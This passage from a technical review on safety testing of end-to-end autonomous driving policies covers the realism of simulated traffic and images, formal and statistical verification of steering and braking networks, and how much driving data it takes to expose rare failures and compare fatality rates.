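All such estimates depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. A follow-up paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked its simulated traffic by letting simulated humans drive in it. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The match is reassuring, although people may drive differently around an automated car, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* points out.

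Liu and colleagues then ran about 3,500 laps with Autoware, an open-source modular system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Crashes were frequent enough, at one every 330 miles, that plain simulation could also have measured the rate. The laps were more useful for exposing faults. In one lap, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction module did not account for traffic lights. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every vehicle, so the estimate leaves out any crash caused by failing to see something.

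### Realistic images

An end-to-end policy takes images as input, so its simulator has to generate them. Unrealistic images can cause a crash that would never happen on a road, or hide a real one by leaving out the glare that would have caused it. Testers generate these images in three main ways.

Game engines, such as the one behind CARLA, draw the scene from hand-built models of roads, cars and people. The tester can place anything anywhere, and the simulator records exact positions, so it can detect when the car hits something. To change the paint on the stopped car at dusk from white to black, the tester changes one number. The weakness is that surfaces, shadows and camera noise differ from those in real video.

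Neural reconstruction builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from a recorded drive. The software adjusts the model, often made of millions of small coloured blobs, until its renderings match the recorded images. It can then render the scene from positions the recording car never occupied. Close to the recorded path, the results can be very good, as in Cao and colleagues' test, where rendered images barely lowered a policy's score. Farther away, the software has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded. A rare failure may also need a vehicle that wasn't in the recording, which the tester has to insert with plausible lighting and shadows.

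A generative world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It can produce events that nobody recorded or modelled by hand, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. But it may also change an object's shape between frames or let two objects overlap, and without a record of exact positions it can be hard to tell whether the car hit anything. Importance sampling is also awkward, because even if a tester can calculate how likely the network was to generate a falling mattress, that isn't how often mattresses fall on real roads.

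*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of the 179 that tried to reduce the differences, 14 used diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and only six used neural rendering. Only 61 of the 235 measured more than one kind of agreement with reality, such as the similarity of the images and of the car's behavior. A study that measures only the images can show that they look more real, but not that the policy would pass and fail the same tests on a road.

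A policy can perform differently in two simulators that both look realistic. For example, the policies that Gao and colleagues tested handled turns much worse in photorealistic simulators that the policies' developers hadn't used.

### From simulated crashes to real ones

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't happen in reality, from false confidence, which comes from real failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce. They cite Stocco and others' comparison of a small physical car with its digital twin as evidence that failures may carry over only partly from simulation to the physical car. Results from a scale model can't establish how well failures carry over to a full-size car.

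Liu and colleagues repeated their Autoware test with a full-size Lincoln on a track, using virtual traffic. They saw several types of crash, consistent with the simulation. In one, the Lincoln had a green light and braked too late to avoid a virtual car running a red light. These results suggest that the simulated crashes didn't result from an unrealistic model of the Lincoln's brakes or steering. They provide no evidence about failures caused by images, because the Lincoln, like the simulated car, received the positions of the other vehicles directly.

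They also tested a Tesla with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which had to rely on its own cameras. A dummy car turned across its path in five runs and a dummy child crossed the road in five others, with timing set to require anything from gentle braking to harder braking than almost any human driver uses. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten. With ten runs, the true failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 26%. The runs were also based on data on human braking, not on a search for the Tesla's weaknesses.

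To learn how far to trust a simulator, a tester should repeat on a track a sample of its crashes and a sample of the drives that the policy passed. Repeating only the crashes can show which of them don't happen in reality, but not which of the passed drives would fail there. Liu and colleagues' track can also insert virtual vehicles into the live camera image, so an end-to-end policy could drive a real car toward a simulated hazard without endangering anyone. The road, light and camera would be real, leaving only the inserted vehicle's appearance in doubt.

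## What can be proved about an end-to-end policy?

Simulated drives can test only some fog densities and sun angles, not every value in between. Formal verification can cover these gaps by computing a guarantee that holds for every input in a mathematically defined set. So far researchers have managed this only for small driving networks and narrow sets, such as every blend of a clear image with a foggy one.

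### Why "detect every pedestrian" can't be proved

A proof needs a precise statement about the network's inputs and outputs. The output is easy to specify, for example "the planned speed is below 10 km/h". The input is harder because an image is a list of pixel brightnesses, and nobody has a formula for which lists show a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be a few dark pixels at dusk or a pair of legs behind a van. A second network trained to recognise pedestrians could serve as the definition, but then the proof would only show that the policy's output is consistent with that network's classifications, including the wrong ones.

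*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) considers the set of all images with a car five metres ahead. That set is hard to define because it depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise reports that there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might encounter.

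So researchers define a smaller set. Usually they start from one image *x*₀ and let every pixel change independently by up to a small amount ε:

|*xᵢ* − *x*₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

Letting every pixel change independently by up to ε is reasonable for sensor noise but describes fog and night poorly. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and nightfall darkens some pixels by 0.5. To include the night image, ε has to be at least 0.5, and then a mid-grey pixel can be anything from black to white. The set then also contains images with the lane lines in other places, where a good policy should steer differently. With a small ε, the set contains no night images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for verification software in which one set of tasks allows each pixel to change by 1/255, a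 single brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

### Bound propagation with two neurons

Even a small set contains far too many images to test one by one. Bound propagation instead uses the network's trained weights to calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains the output for every image in the set.

Suppose the only input is the strength of the fog, *s*, from 0 to 1. The network has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

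*a* = max(0, *s*)

*b* = max(0, *s* − 0.5)

steering change in degrees = *a* − 2*b*

Without fog, the steering change is zero. In full fog, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, so the change is again zero. A tester who tries only these two cases sees no change, but in half-strength fog the steering changes by half a degree.

The simplest kind of bound propagation treats the neurons separately. Over the whole range of *s*, *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, so the steering change lies between 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are valid but loose, since the true range is 0 to 0.5. The upper bound combines *a* = 1 with *b* = 0, but no value of *s* produces both.

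A better method encloses each neuron between straight lines in *s*, which keeps track of how both depend on *s*. Here *b* lies between zero and the line *s*/2. The steering change is therefore at least *s* − 2(*s*/2) = 0 and at most *s*, which gives a range of 0 to 1. The verifier can also split the set at *s* = 0.5. Below that point, *b* is zero and the change is *s*. Above it, *b* is *s* − 0.5 and the change is 1 − *s*. Each half gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5.

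If the safe limit were 0.8 degrees, only the version with splitting would prove this network safe. A failed proof can therefore mean that the network has a fault or just that the bounds are too loose.

### From fog to a steering limit

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to monolithic steering networks in CARLA. They used two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in a mix of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The networks only steer, and a separate controller holds the car at 20 mph (32 km/h).

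At each position on the route, the simulator rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint. The set to verify is every blend of the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* (*x*_cond − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

This replaces thousands of independent pixels with one unknown number. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula. It reproduced the look of CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. They also rejected real photographs because the clear and foggy versions came from separate drives with slightly different viewpoints.

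However, a blend is not quite the same as thinner fog. In the standard model, contrast falls exponentially with fog density. An object that keeps 1% of its contrast in full fog would keep 10% in fog half as dense, but in a half-and-half blend it keeps about 50%. Some of the blended images may therefore not match any real weather.

To judge the steering, they needed to know how large an error the car can afford. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the car holds a small steering error Δδ (in radians) for *T* seconds, it moves sideways by about

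*y* = *v*² *T*² Δδ / (2*L*),

where *v* is its speed, 8.94 metres per second, and *L* is its wheelbase, 3.005 metres. Ghalan and colleagues set *T* to 1.85 seconds, as an estimate of how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Setting *y* to 0.668 then gives a tolerance of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

At each position, the verifier splits the range of *s* into 16 pieces and bounds how far the steering can move from the same network's output on the clear image. It then averages these bounds over the route. A network is certified for a condition if the average change can't exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction, even when the strength varies between positions. Verifying the arterial's 133 positions takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

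Because the criterion is an average, a tester trying ten strengths at each position can find the worst combination by choosing the worst strength at each position separately, which takes 1,330 images. Ghalan and colleagues point out that there are 10¹³³ combinations of these strengths, but that count overstates the proof's advantage over testing. The proof does add coverage of the strengths between those ten.

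### How the certificates compared with driving

Each network also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. The table gives the driving result first, then the verifier's verdict.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Passed, certified | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
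| Arterial, clear only | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified | Failed, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Passed, not certified | Passed, not certified | Passed, certified |

(The table leaves out clear conditions, where the steering change is zero by definition.)

Ten of the 12 verdicts match how the networks drove, and no certified network left its lane. All six highway verdicts were correct, but they are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose *T* from the highway laps, based on the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane. The arterial is a fairer test because they reused the same *T* there, and four of its six verdicts were correct.

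The two disagreements were in fog and at night, where the mixed-trained network drove the arterial safely but got no certificate. Ghalan and colleagues found specific combinations of strengths that push the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance, so loose bounds do not explain the refusals. Weather is unlikely to produce these combinations, because the strength would have to change along the road in just the way that always pushes the steering to the same side. The refusal in fog may still be a useful warning. When the researchers trained 16 more networks of this kind and applied a stricter driving test, none passed, and every one that reached the fog laps failed there.

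The verifier bounds how much a condition changes the steering but does not measure how good the steering was to begin with, so the arterial certificate for low sun is less reassuring than it sounds. This network already strayed 0.40 metres from the lane centre in clear conditions. On the low-sun laps it strayed up to 0.67 metres, which is the entire margin. At night, where it had no certificate, it strayed only 0.30 metres.

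### Do intermediate strengths explain the failures?

The most striking claim in the study concerns the clear-trained network on the arterial. These are its average steering changes as multiples of the tolerance, with the same strength applied along the whole route:

| Condition | At full strength | Worst strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at *s* = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at *s* = 0.60 |

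A check at full strength alone would have passed both conditions, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the worse results at intermediate strengths, but those results can't explain it by themselves, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated change was within tolerance. The criterion passed conditions in which the car failed, which suggests a problem with the criterion. Whether the intermediate strengths are dangerous remains open, and finding out would take laps at those strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues plan for future work.

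Averaging over the route is a likely cause. The 0.84-degree tolerance is based on an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers about 213 seconds of driving. Suppose fog makes the car steer 8.4 degrees too far left for about three seconds, or two of the 133 positions, and has no effect elsewhere. The average change is 0.13 degrees, far below the limit, but by the formula above the car leaves its lane in 0.6 seconds. Errors to the left in one bend can also cancel errors to the right in another.

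Ghalan and colleagues tried judging each network by its single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would fit their derivation better, but it would need more images, because the verifier currently checks only one every 14 metres.

The fog result also depends heavily on *T*. Reducing *T* from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds brings the fog value of 1.01 within tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, roughly how long a surprised human driver takes to react, fog would fall to 0.66, and the combinations on which the mixed-trained network lost its two certificates would also be within tolerance. Low sun would still exceed the limit at 1.23. Ghalan and colleagues report that their highway verdicts hold over a wide range of *T*, but the arterial verdicts are more sensitive to it.

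### Following the car step by step

The certificates concern images from fixed positions, so they don't cover the images the camera would record after the car had drifted. Closed-loop reachability covers these by calculating every state the car could be in after each step, but the calculation needs a formula for how the camera turns a state into an image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaced the camera with a generative network that turns the vehicle's position into an image, and used it to prove that a simulated aircraft would stay on the runway from a large region of starting positions.

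For a car approaching a stopped car, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start with a small box of distances and speeds, such as 30.0 to 30.6 metres and 10.0 to 10.3 metres per second.
2. Bound every pixel that the camera model could produce for states in the box.
3. Bound the braking commands that the policy could give for those pixels.
4. Use the equations of motion to calculate a new box that contains every possible next state.
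5. Repeat until the car has stopped in every case, which proves the starting box safe, or until the box reaches the obstacle, which leaves the question open.

The boxes tend to grow because each step adds some overestimation. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and rounded each new box up to whole cells. Even a slow car 60 metres away might just cross into the next cell during one step. The calculation then allowed it to be anywhere in that cell, so after enough steps it appeared able to reach the obstacle. This method proved no cells safe. Treating three steps as one calculation proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

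When the policy updated its braking five times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because fewer steps added looseness to the analysis. But the car braked slightly worse, so a design that is easier to verify isn't necessarily safer.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all 10,000 cells of the original 20-updates-a-second version, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. The computation took 1,043 hours of GPU time. Much of the improvement came from also working backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it. Most of the unsafe cells are not due to faults in the policy, because even with the maximum braking in this model, about 7.9 metres per second squared, a car couldn't stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states.

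On a colour version of the problem, Akinwande and colleagues used a better camera model that also varies the height of the sun. After 550 hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe. Nearly all of the other 1,825 were still waiting for analysis. The researchers estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

Both versions use 32-by-32-pixel images and split the policy into two networks. One estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the other turns this estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to verify a network that turns a 96-by-96-pixel image directly into a braking command. The car started 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle at just over 6 metres per second. With a limit of 800 seconds on an ordinary processor,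 their best method left 55.55% of the starting conditions undecided. On average, about 78% of the looseness in their bounds came from bounding the images and the network's response to them, and the rest came from the equations of motion.

All these guarantees apply to the camera model, and nobody has proved how closely it matches a real camera. The simulators in the previous section have the same problem with realism, but here the camera model must also be simple enough to verify. The only fully settled version uses the less realistic camera model, which scored 0.449 against CARLA's images on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. The colour model scored 0.823, but it varies only the sun, so even a complete proof would not cover a stopped car with darker paint.

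### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction avoids modelling the camera by measuring how wrong the perception network has been on past drives. The tester records the largest perception error on each of *N* drives and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a guarantee with probability 1 − α, the bound is the error at position

⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. The largest error on a new drive from the same source will be within this bound with a probability of at least 95%.

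Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined such bounds with reachability in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. The errors in their tests were larger in some places, such as near a corner, so they divided the space into regions with separate bounds. They split the 5% allowance among the regions so that the chance of breaking any bound during a drive is at most 5%. The reachability calculation then assumes the worst error allowed in each region.

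They tested this on Mountain Car, a simple benchmark in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser scans to take a corner. For each, they set the bounds with 2,000 drives and checked them on another 2,000. For the racing car, the bounds held on 97.5% of the test drives, and the calculation showed that the car would stay at least 20.95 cm from the walls whenever the bounds held. The largest distance an earlier method could guarantee, using bounds that vary with time instead of place, was 19.99 cm. On Mountain Car, the new method made the set of reachable states about 21% smaller. The calculations took 212 hours for the racing car and 256 for the best Mountain Car result.

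The guarantee holds only if new drives come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same perception network and controller, so a software update or a new city requires fresh recordings. The equations of motion must also be correct, and the perception network must output an estimate that the tester can compare with the truth. A monolithic policy outputs no such estimate, but the tester could apply conformal prediction directly to the outcome of each drive, such as the smallest distance to another car.

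Even if all the assumptions hold, 95% is a low standard for driving. It is also an average, so it can hide a rare set of conditions, such as driving at dusk, in which the bounds always fail. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded drives, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

### Policies the size of those in cars

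The largest perception network that Akinwande and colleagues tried had 1.73 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the roughly 2 billion in NVIDIA's compressed on-board model. In about ten hours of GPU time, they verified ten cells with this network, compared with 120 for a simpler one of 98,000 parameters. The larger network was more than twice as accurate at judging distance, so choosing the one that is easier to verify means losing accuracy.

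A network's type, as well as its size, affects what can be proved about it. The larger network uses attention, the main mechanism in language models and therefore in vision-language-action policies. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. Akinwande and colleagues call finding efficient bounds for attention an open problem.

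The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only one pixel. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Its object detector is a cut-down version of a well-known one and takes 52-by-52-pixel images. A production policy may take video from several cameras, and a closed-loop proof has to repeat the whole calculation at every step.

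Proofs about one image and one unknown number, like those of Ghalan and colleagues, will probably be the first to work for larger networks. Ghalan and colleagues kept their networks small by training them to copy a larger one that they did not verify. A carmaker could do the same, but it would have to put the small network in the car, because the proof doesn't apply to the large one.

The verification software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and they include some tasks with known answers to catch bugs. Rounding is another source of error, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Akinwande and colleagues recheck some of their calculations at higher precision but don't claim to rule out rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. Storing a network's weights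 with fewer digits so that it runs faster in the car produces a slightly different network, which needs its own proof.

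## How much driving data does it take to expose a rare failure?

Nobody can yet prove much about a policy as large as those in production cars, so developers still have to drive it and count failures. This quickly exposes a fault that causes a failure every few hundred kilometres. Tests of the fatality rate require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the tester wants to show.

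### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a policy fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than once in 1,000.

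The same rule works for distance. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 272 million miles (438 million km) without a death. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a newer federal estimate of 1.02 for January to June, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the rate was also lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second, so the full-year figure is the better benchmark.

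*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this calculation famous. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09, it arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Fleets have since grown, and a million customers' cars driving 25 miles a day each would cover the distance in 11 days. But their drivers would intervene when something went wrong, and the evidence would come only after the cars were on the road. In a mailing-list discussion of the calculation, one participant compared this with aviation, where it is harder to tell whether a new type of airliner will be safe than whether existing types have been.

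Good cars can also easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the benchmark has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. To have an even chance, it must be about 4.3 times as safe.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because a thousand cars driving in one city for a week experience only one week of that city's weather. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a power outage in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo robotaxis at once. A fleet could have driven millions of miles there beforehand without encountering such an outage.

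### Comparing two systems takes much longer

A clean record can put a limit on a failure rate, but measuring the rate takes failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances for fatality rates:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Distance |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million miles |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles |
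| Show that a car 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion miles |
| Show that a car 5% safer than humans is safer | 215 billion miles |

The last two rows give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. They also treat the human rate as known exactly. If λ₁ is the human rate and λ₂ the car's, the distance is

*n* = 2.487² · λ₂ / (λ₁ − λ₂)²,

where 2.487 combines the 95% and the 80%. A carmaker comparing two versions of its own policy has to measure both rates, so λ₁ + λ₂ replaces λ₂ in the numerator. For a 20% difference at this level of safety, each version would need about 25.5 billion miles, or 93 times the distance for the zero-failure bound.

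Testing a car takes more kilometres on roads where fatal accidents are rarer. For a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres, ten times the average distance between fatal accidents. The estimate assumes that the car is about twice as safe as existing traffic, and such a car would have a roughly even chance of passing.

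Measuring more frequent outcomes takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock's estimate falls from 11 billion miles for deaths to 65 million for police-reported crashes. However, a policy that has fewer minor collisions doesn't necessarily cause fewer deaths.

### A slice that is 0.1% of driving

The zero-failure rule also gives the distance needed to expose a fault. If a policy fails once every *D* kilometres on average, a tester who drives 3*D* kilometres has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

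In the earlier example, low sun made up 0.1% of driving, and the two versions failed in it once every 10,000 km and once every 200 km. The table shows the total test distance needed when the cars drive as customers do, and when the tester raises low sun to 20% of the distance by sending them out at dawn and dusk on east-west roads. The last row shows the distance needed to show that the fatality rate in low sun is no higher than the 2025 US average.

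| Rate in low sun | Low-sun distance needed | Total at 0.1% | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure per 200 km | 600 km | 600,000 km | 3,000 km |
| One failure per 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 30 million km | 150,000 km |
| 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 438 million km | 438 billion km | 2.2 billion km |

Targeted driving cuts every total by a factor of 200. A small test fleet could then drive the totals in the first two rows, but not the third. Without targeting, the third total would take about a month of driving by every vehicle in the United States.

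DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* makes the general case for such targeting. As in importance sampling, the tester then has to weight the failure rate in low sun by the share of real driving that happens in low sun. The low-sun drives also have to resemble customers' drives, because a tester would learn little about wet streets at dawn from three thousand kilometres on one dry road at dusk.

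### After a software update or in a new city

All these calculations assume that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. An update to an end-to-end policy can change every weight in the network, so a new version might be worse in situations where the old one was reliable.

Starting again from zero after each update would be too pessimistic, though, since most updates aren't disasters. In the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor describes research on how much mileage adds to the confidence developers already had. Later work by the same group allows for changes in the car or its use. The contributor warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that initial confidence.

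Suppose the old version was as safe as human drivers, and the developer believes there is a 90% chance that an update leaves safety unchanged and a 10% chance that it makes deaths ten times as frequent. More miles with the old version can't reduce the 10%, because it concerns the update. Driving the new version 27 million miles without a death would reduce it to about 0.7%. That is a tenth of the distance needed to test the new version from scratch, but the saving depends entirely on the 90% estimate, which the developer has to justify.

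One way to check whether old mileage still applies to a new version is to run both versions on the old recordings. Where their plans agree closely, the old mileage is still relevant, and new driving can focus on situations where they differ. The comparison is an open-loop test, so it only partially supports reusing the old mileage.

For a new city, the developer can keep the failure rate of each slice and change only its share of the driving. This doesn't work if the failure rates within slices are different there. Ghalan and colleagues found that their networks had more trouble with fog on the arterial road than on the highway, and they ruled out network size, image resolution and an unlucky training run as explanations. The remaining difference was the road. The arterial road's tightest bends had a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway, so "fog" was evidently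 too broad a slice for its failure rate to carry over from one road to the other.

### Hazards too rare to repeat

Developers usually drive until something fails, fix it and drive on. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how many different hazards there are. The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cars. Each drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

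| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between repeats of each | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share seen in testing | Practically all | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars have about 1,000 failures in the test. The developers of car 1 see each surprise about ten times and can fix them all. The developers of car 2 fix nearly 1,000 separate problems but improve the car by only 1%.

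*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach safety only by driving and fixing each failure. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" in the slides, and real driving is probably somewhere between the two cars. Many hazards are also related, so one repair can cover sofas, mattresses and fallen trees if the policy learns to stop for any large object in its lane.

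### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can tell the two cars apart by counting repeats. The Good-Turing estimator, which dates from 1953, estimates the chance that the next trial will reveal something new:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials).

Car 2's log would contain about 990 surprises that occurred exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives 0.99 new surprises per million miles, which is the rate that remains after the fixes. Car 1's log would probably contain no surprises that occurred only once, so its estimate would be about zero.

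Developers don't check such a number only once, however. If they look every week and stop at the first good result, they will stop too early more often than the stated 5%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that holds however often the developer looks. The idea is a betting game. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is at least *u*, an imaginary gambler stakes a fraction λ of the pot on every trial. The pot is multiplied by

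1 + λ*u* if nothing new happens, and by 1 − λ(1 − *u*) if something new does.

If the chance is *u* or more, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large pot is evidence that the chance is below *u*. The chance falls as developers discover more failures, so the method also starts new bets along the way.

Li and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on logs of AI coding agents, not on driving. It assumes that test trials are independent draws from the situations the system will meet after release, though an extension allows for a known difference between test and release conditions. The method also requires a decision about what counts as a new kind of failure. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case. A developer who files such cases separately will count many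 more new kinds of failure than one who files them all under "pedestrian". Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it, which is a sensible rule for driving too. But retraining an end-to-end policy may introduce new failures while fixing old ones, so the count should probably start again with each version.

### Collecting rare cases

Large fleets encounter rare situations quickly. If a million cars drive 40 km a day each, something that happens once every 100,000 km will happen 400 times a day. Recognising it is difficult because no company can store and review all the video the cars record.

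A fleet trigger is a rule in the car's software that saves the seconds of data around a specific event, such as hard braking. In shadow mode, a new policy plans paths without controlling the car, which makes this an open-loop test. The car saves the moments when those plans differ from what the driver did. Driver takeovers mark moments when a person judged that the policy was doing badly.

Developers can also search recordings afterwards. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) tested measures of how far another vehicle's movement departs from a model's prediction. It used only two events from Waymo's logs, so it doesn't establish how many false alarms such a search would raise across a fleet. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes the company's tools for finding rare failures and using them for targeted training.

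Each method misses some failures. A hard-braking trigger saves no data when neither the driver nor the policy brakes, and the worst crashes can happen this way. Shadow mode misses cases where the driver and the policy make the same mistake.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo built for testing end-to-end policies in rare situations. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

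The search for such segments combined hand-written rules with a language model that looked for unusual objects. The rules covered situations such as cyclists losing control, debris in the car's path and emergency vehicles blocking the road. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recordings, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original distance.

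That 0.03% is the share of driving that looked difficult, not how often a policy fails. The rules relied on labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction software, so they may have missed objects that the software failed to detect. The dataset is also small for bounding failure rates. The test set averages 137 segments in each of 11 categories, so a policy that handled every segment in a category could still fail in about 2% of such situations.

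Xu and colleagues score the policies with human ratings. For each segment, raters choose the moment when the driver first has to react and grade three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each problem of safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The policy's path then earns, for each rated path,

*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0),

where *s* is the raters' grade and *d* is the distance between the two paths divided by a tolerance. (The calculation is separate for distance along the road and across it, and the larger ratio counts.) The final score takes the best of the three results, averages over the positions at three and five seconds, and is never below 4.

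This measure is fairer than displacement error to a policy that chooses a good alternative path, and the two agreed only loosely on the public leaderboard. But at speeds above about 40 km/h, its tolerance along the road is 4 metres at three seconds and 7.2 metres at five. If the top-rated path brakes from 50 km/h and stops three metres behind a stationary car, a path that ends seven metres further on would hit the car and could still score 10. The minimum score of 4 also hides faults, because a policy that scored 10 in 58% of segments and 4 in the rest would average about 7.5. The leaderboard methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.5 and 8.0.

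### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so they can expose a problem sooner. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a safety argument based on investigating near misses and fixing their causes before a similar case does harm. The paper adds that this argument must account for edge cases that occur together.

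Some researchers go further and use near misses to estimate the crash rate. Extreme-value theory provides a formula for how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. If a near miss is any encounter with a time to collision below one second, the chance that it goes at least *y* seconds further toward a crash is roughly

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where the tester estimates σ (the scale) and ξ (the shape of the tail) from the recorded near misses. A crash is a time to collision of zero, so *y* = 1.

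The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With σ at 0.15 seconds, 0.13% of near misses would be crashes if ξ is almost zero, 1.4% would be if ξ is 0.2, and none could be if ξ is −0.2. The standard error of ξ from 100 near misses is about 0.1, so the tester could barely tell these cases apart.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a power law describes the extremes of both human and automated driving well. A power law corresponds to a positive ξ, so it predicts more crashes than a thin-tailed model would. The paper also reports that current driving models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even after calibration on real data. This is a reason to distrust extrapolation from everyday driving, although it is not a direct test of near misses.

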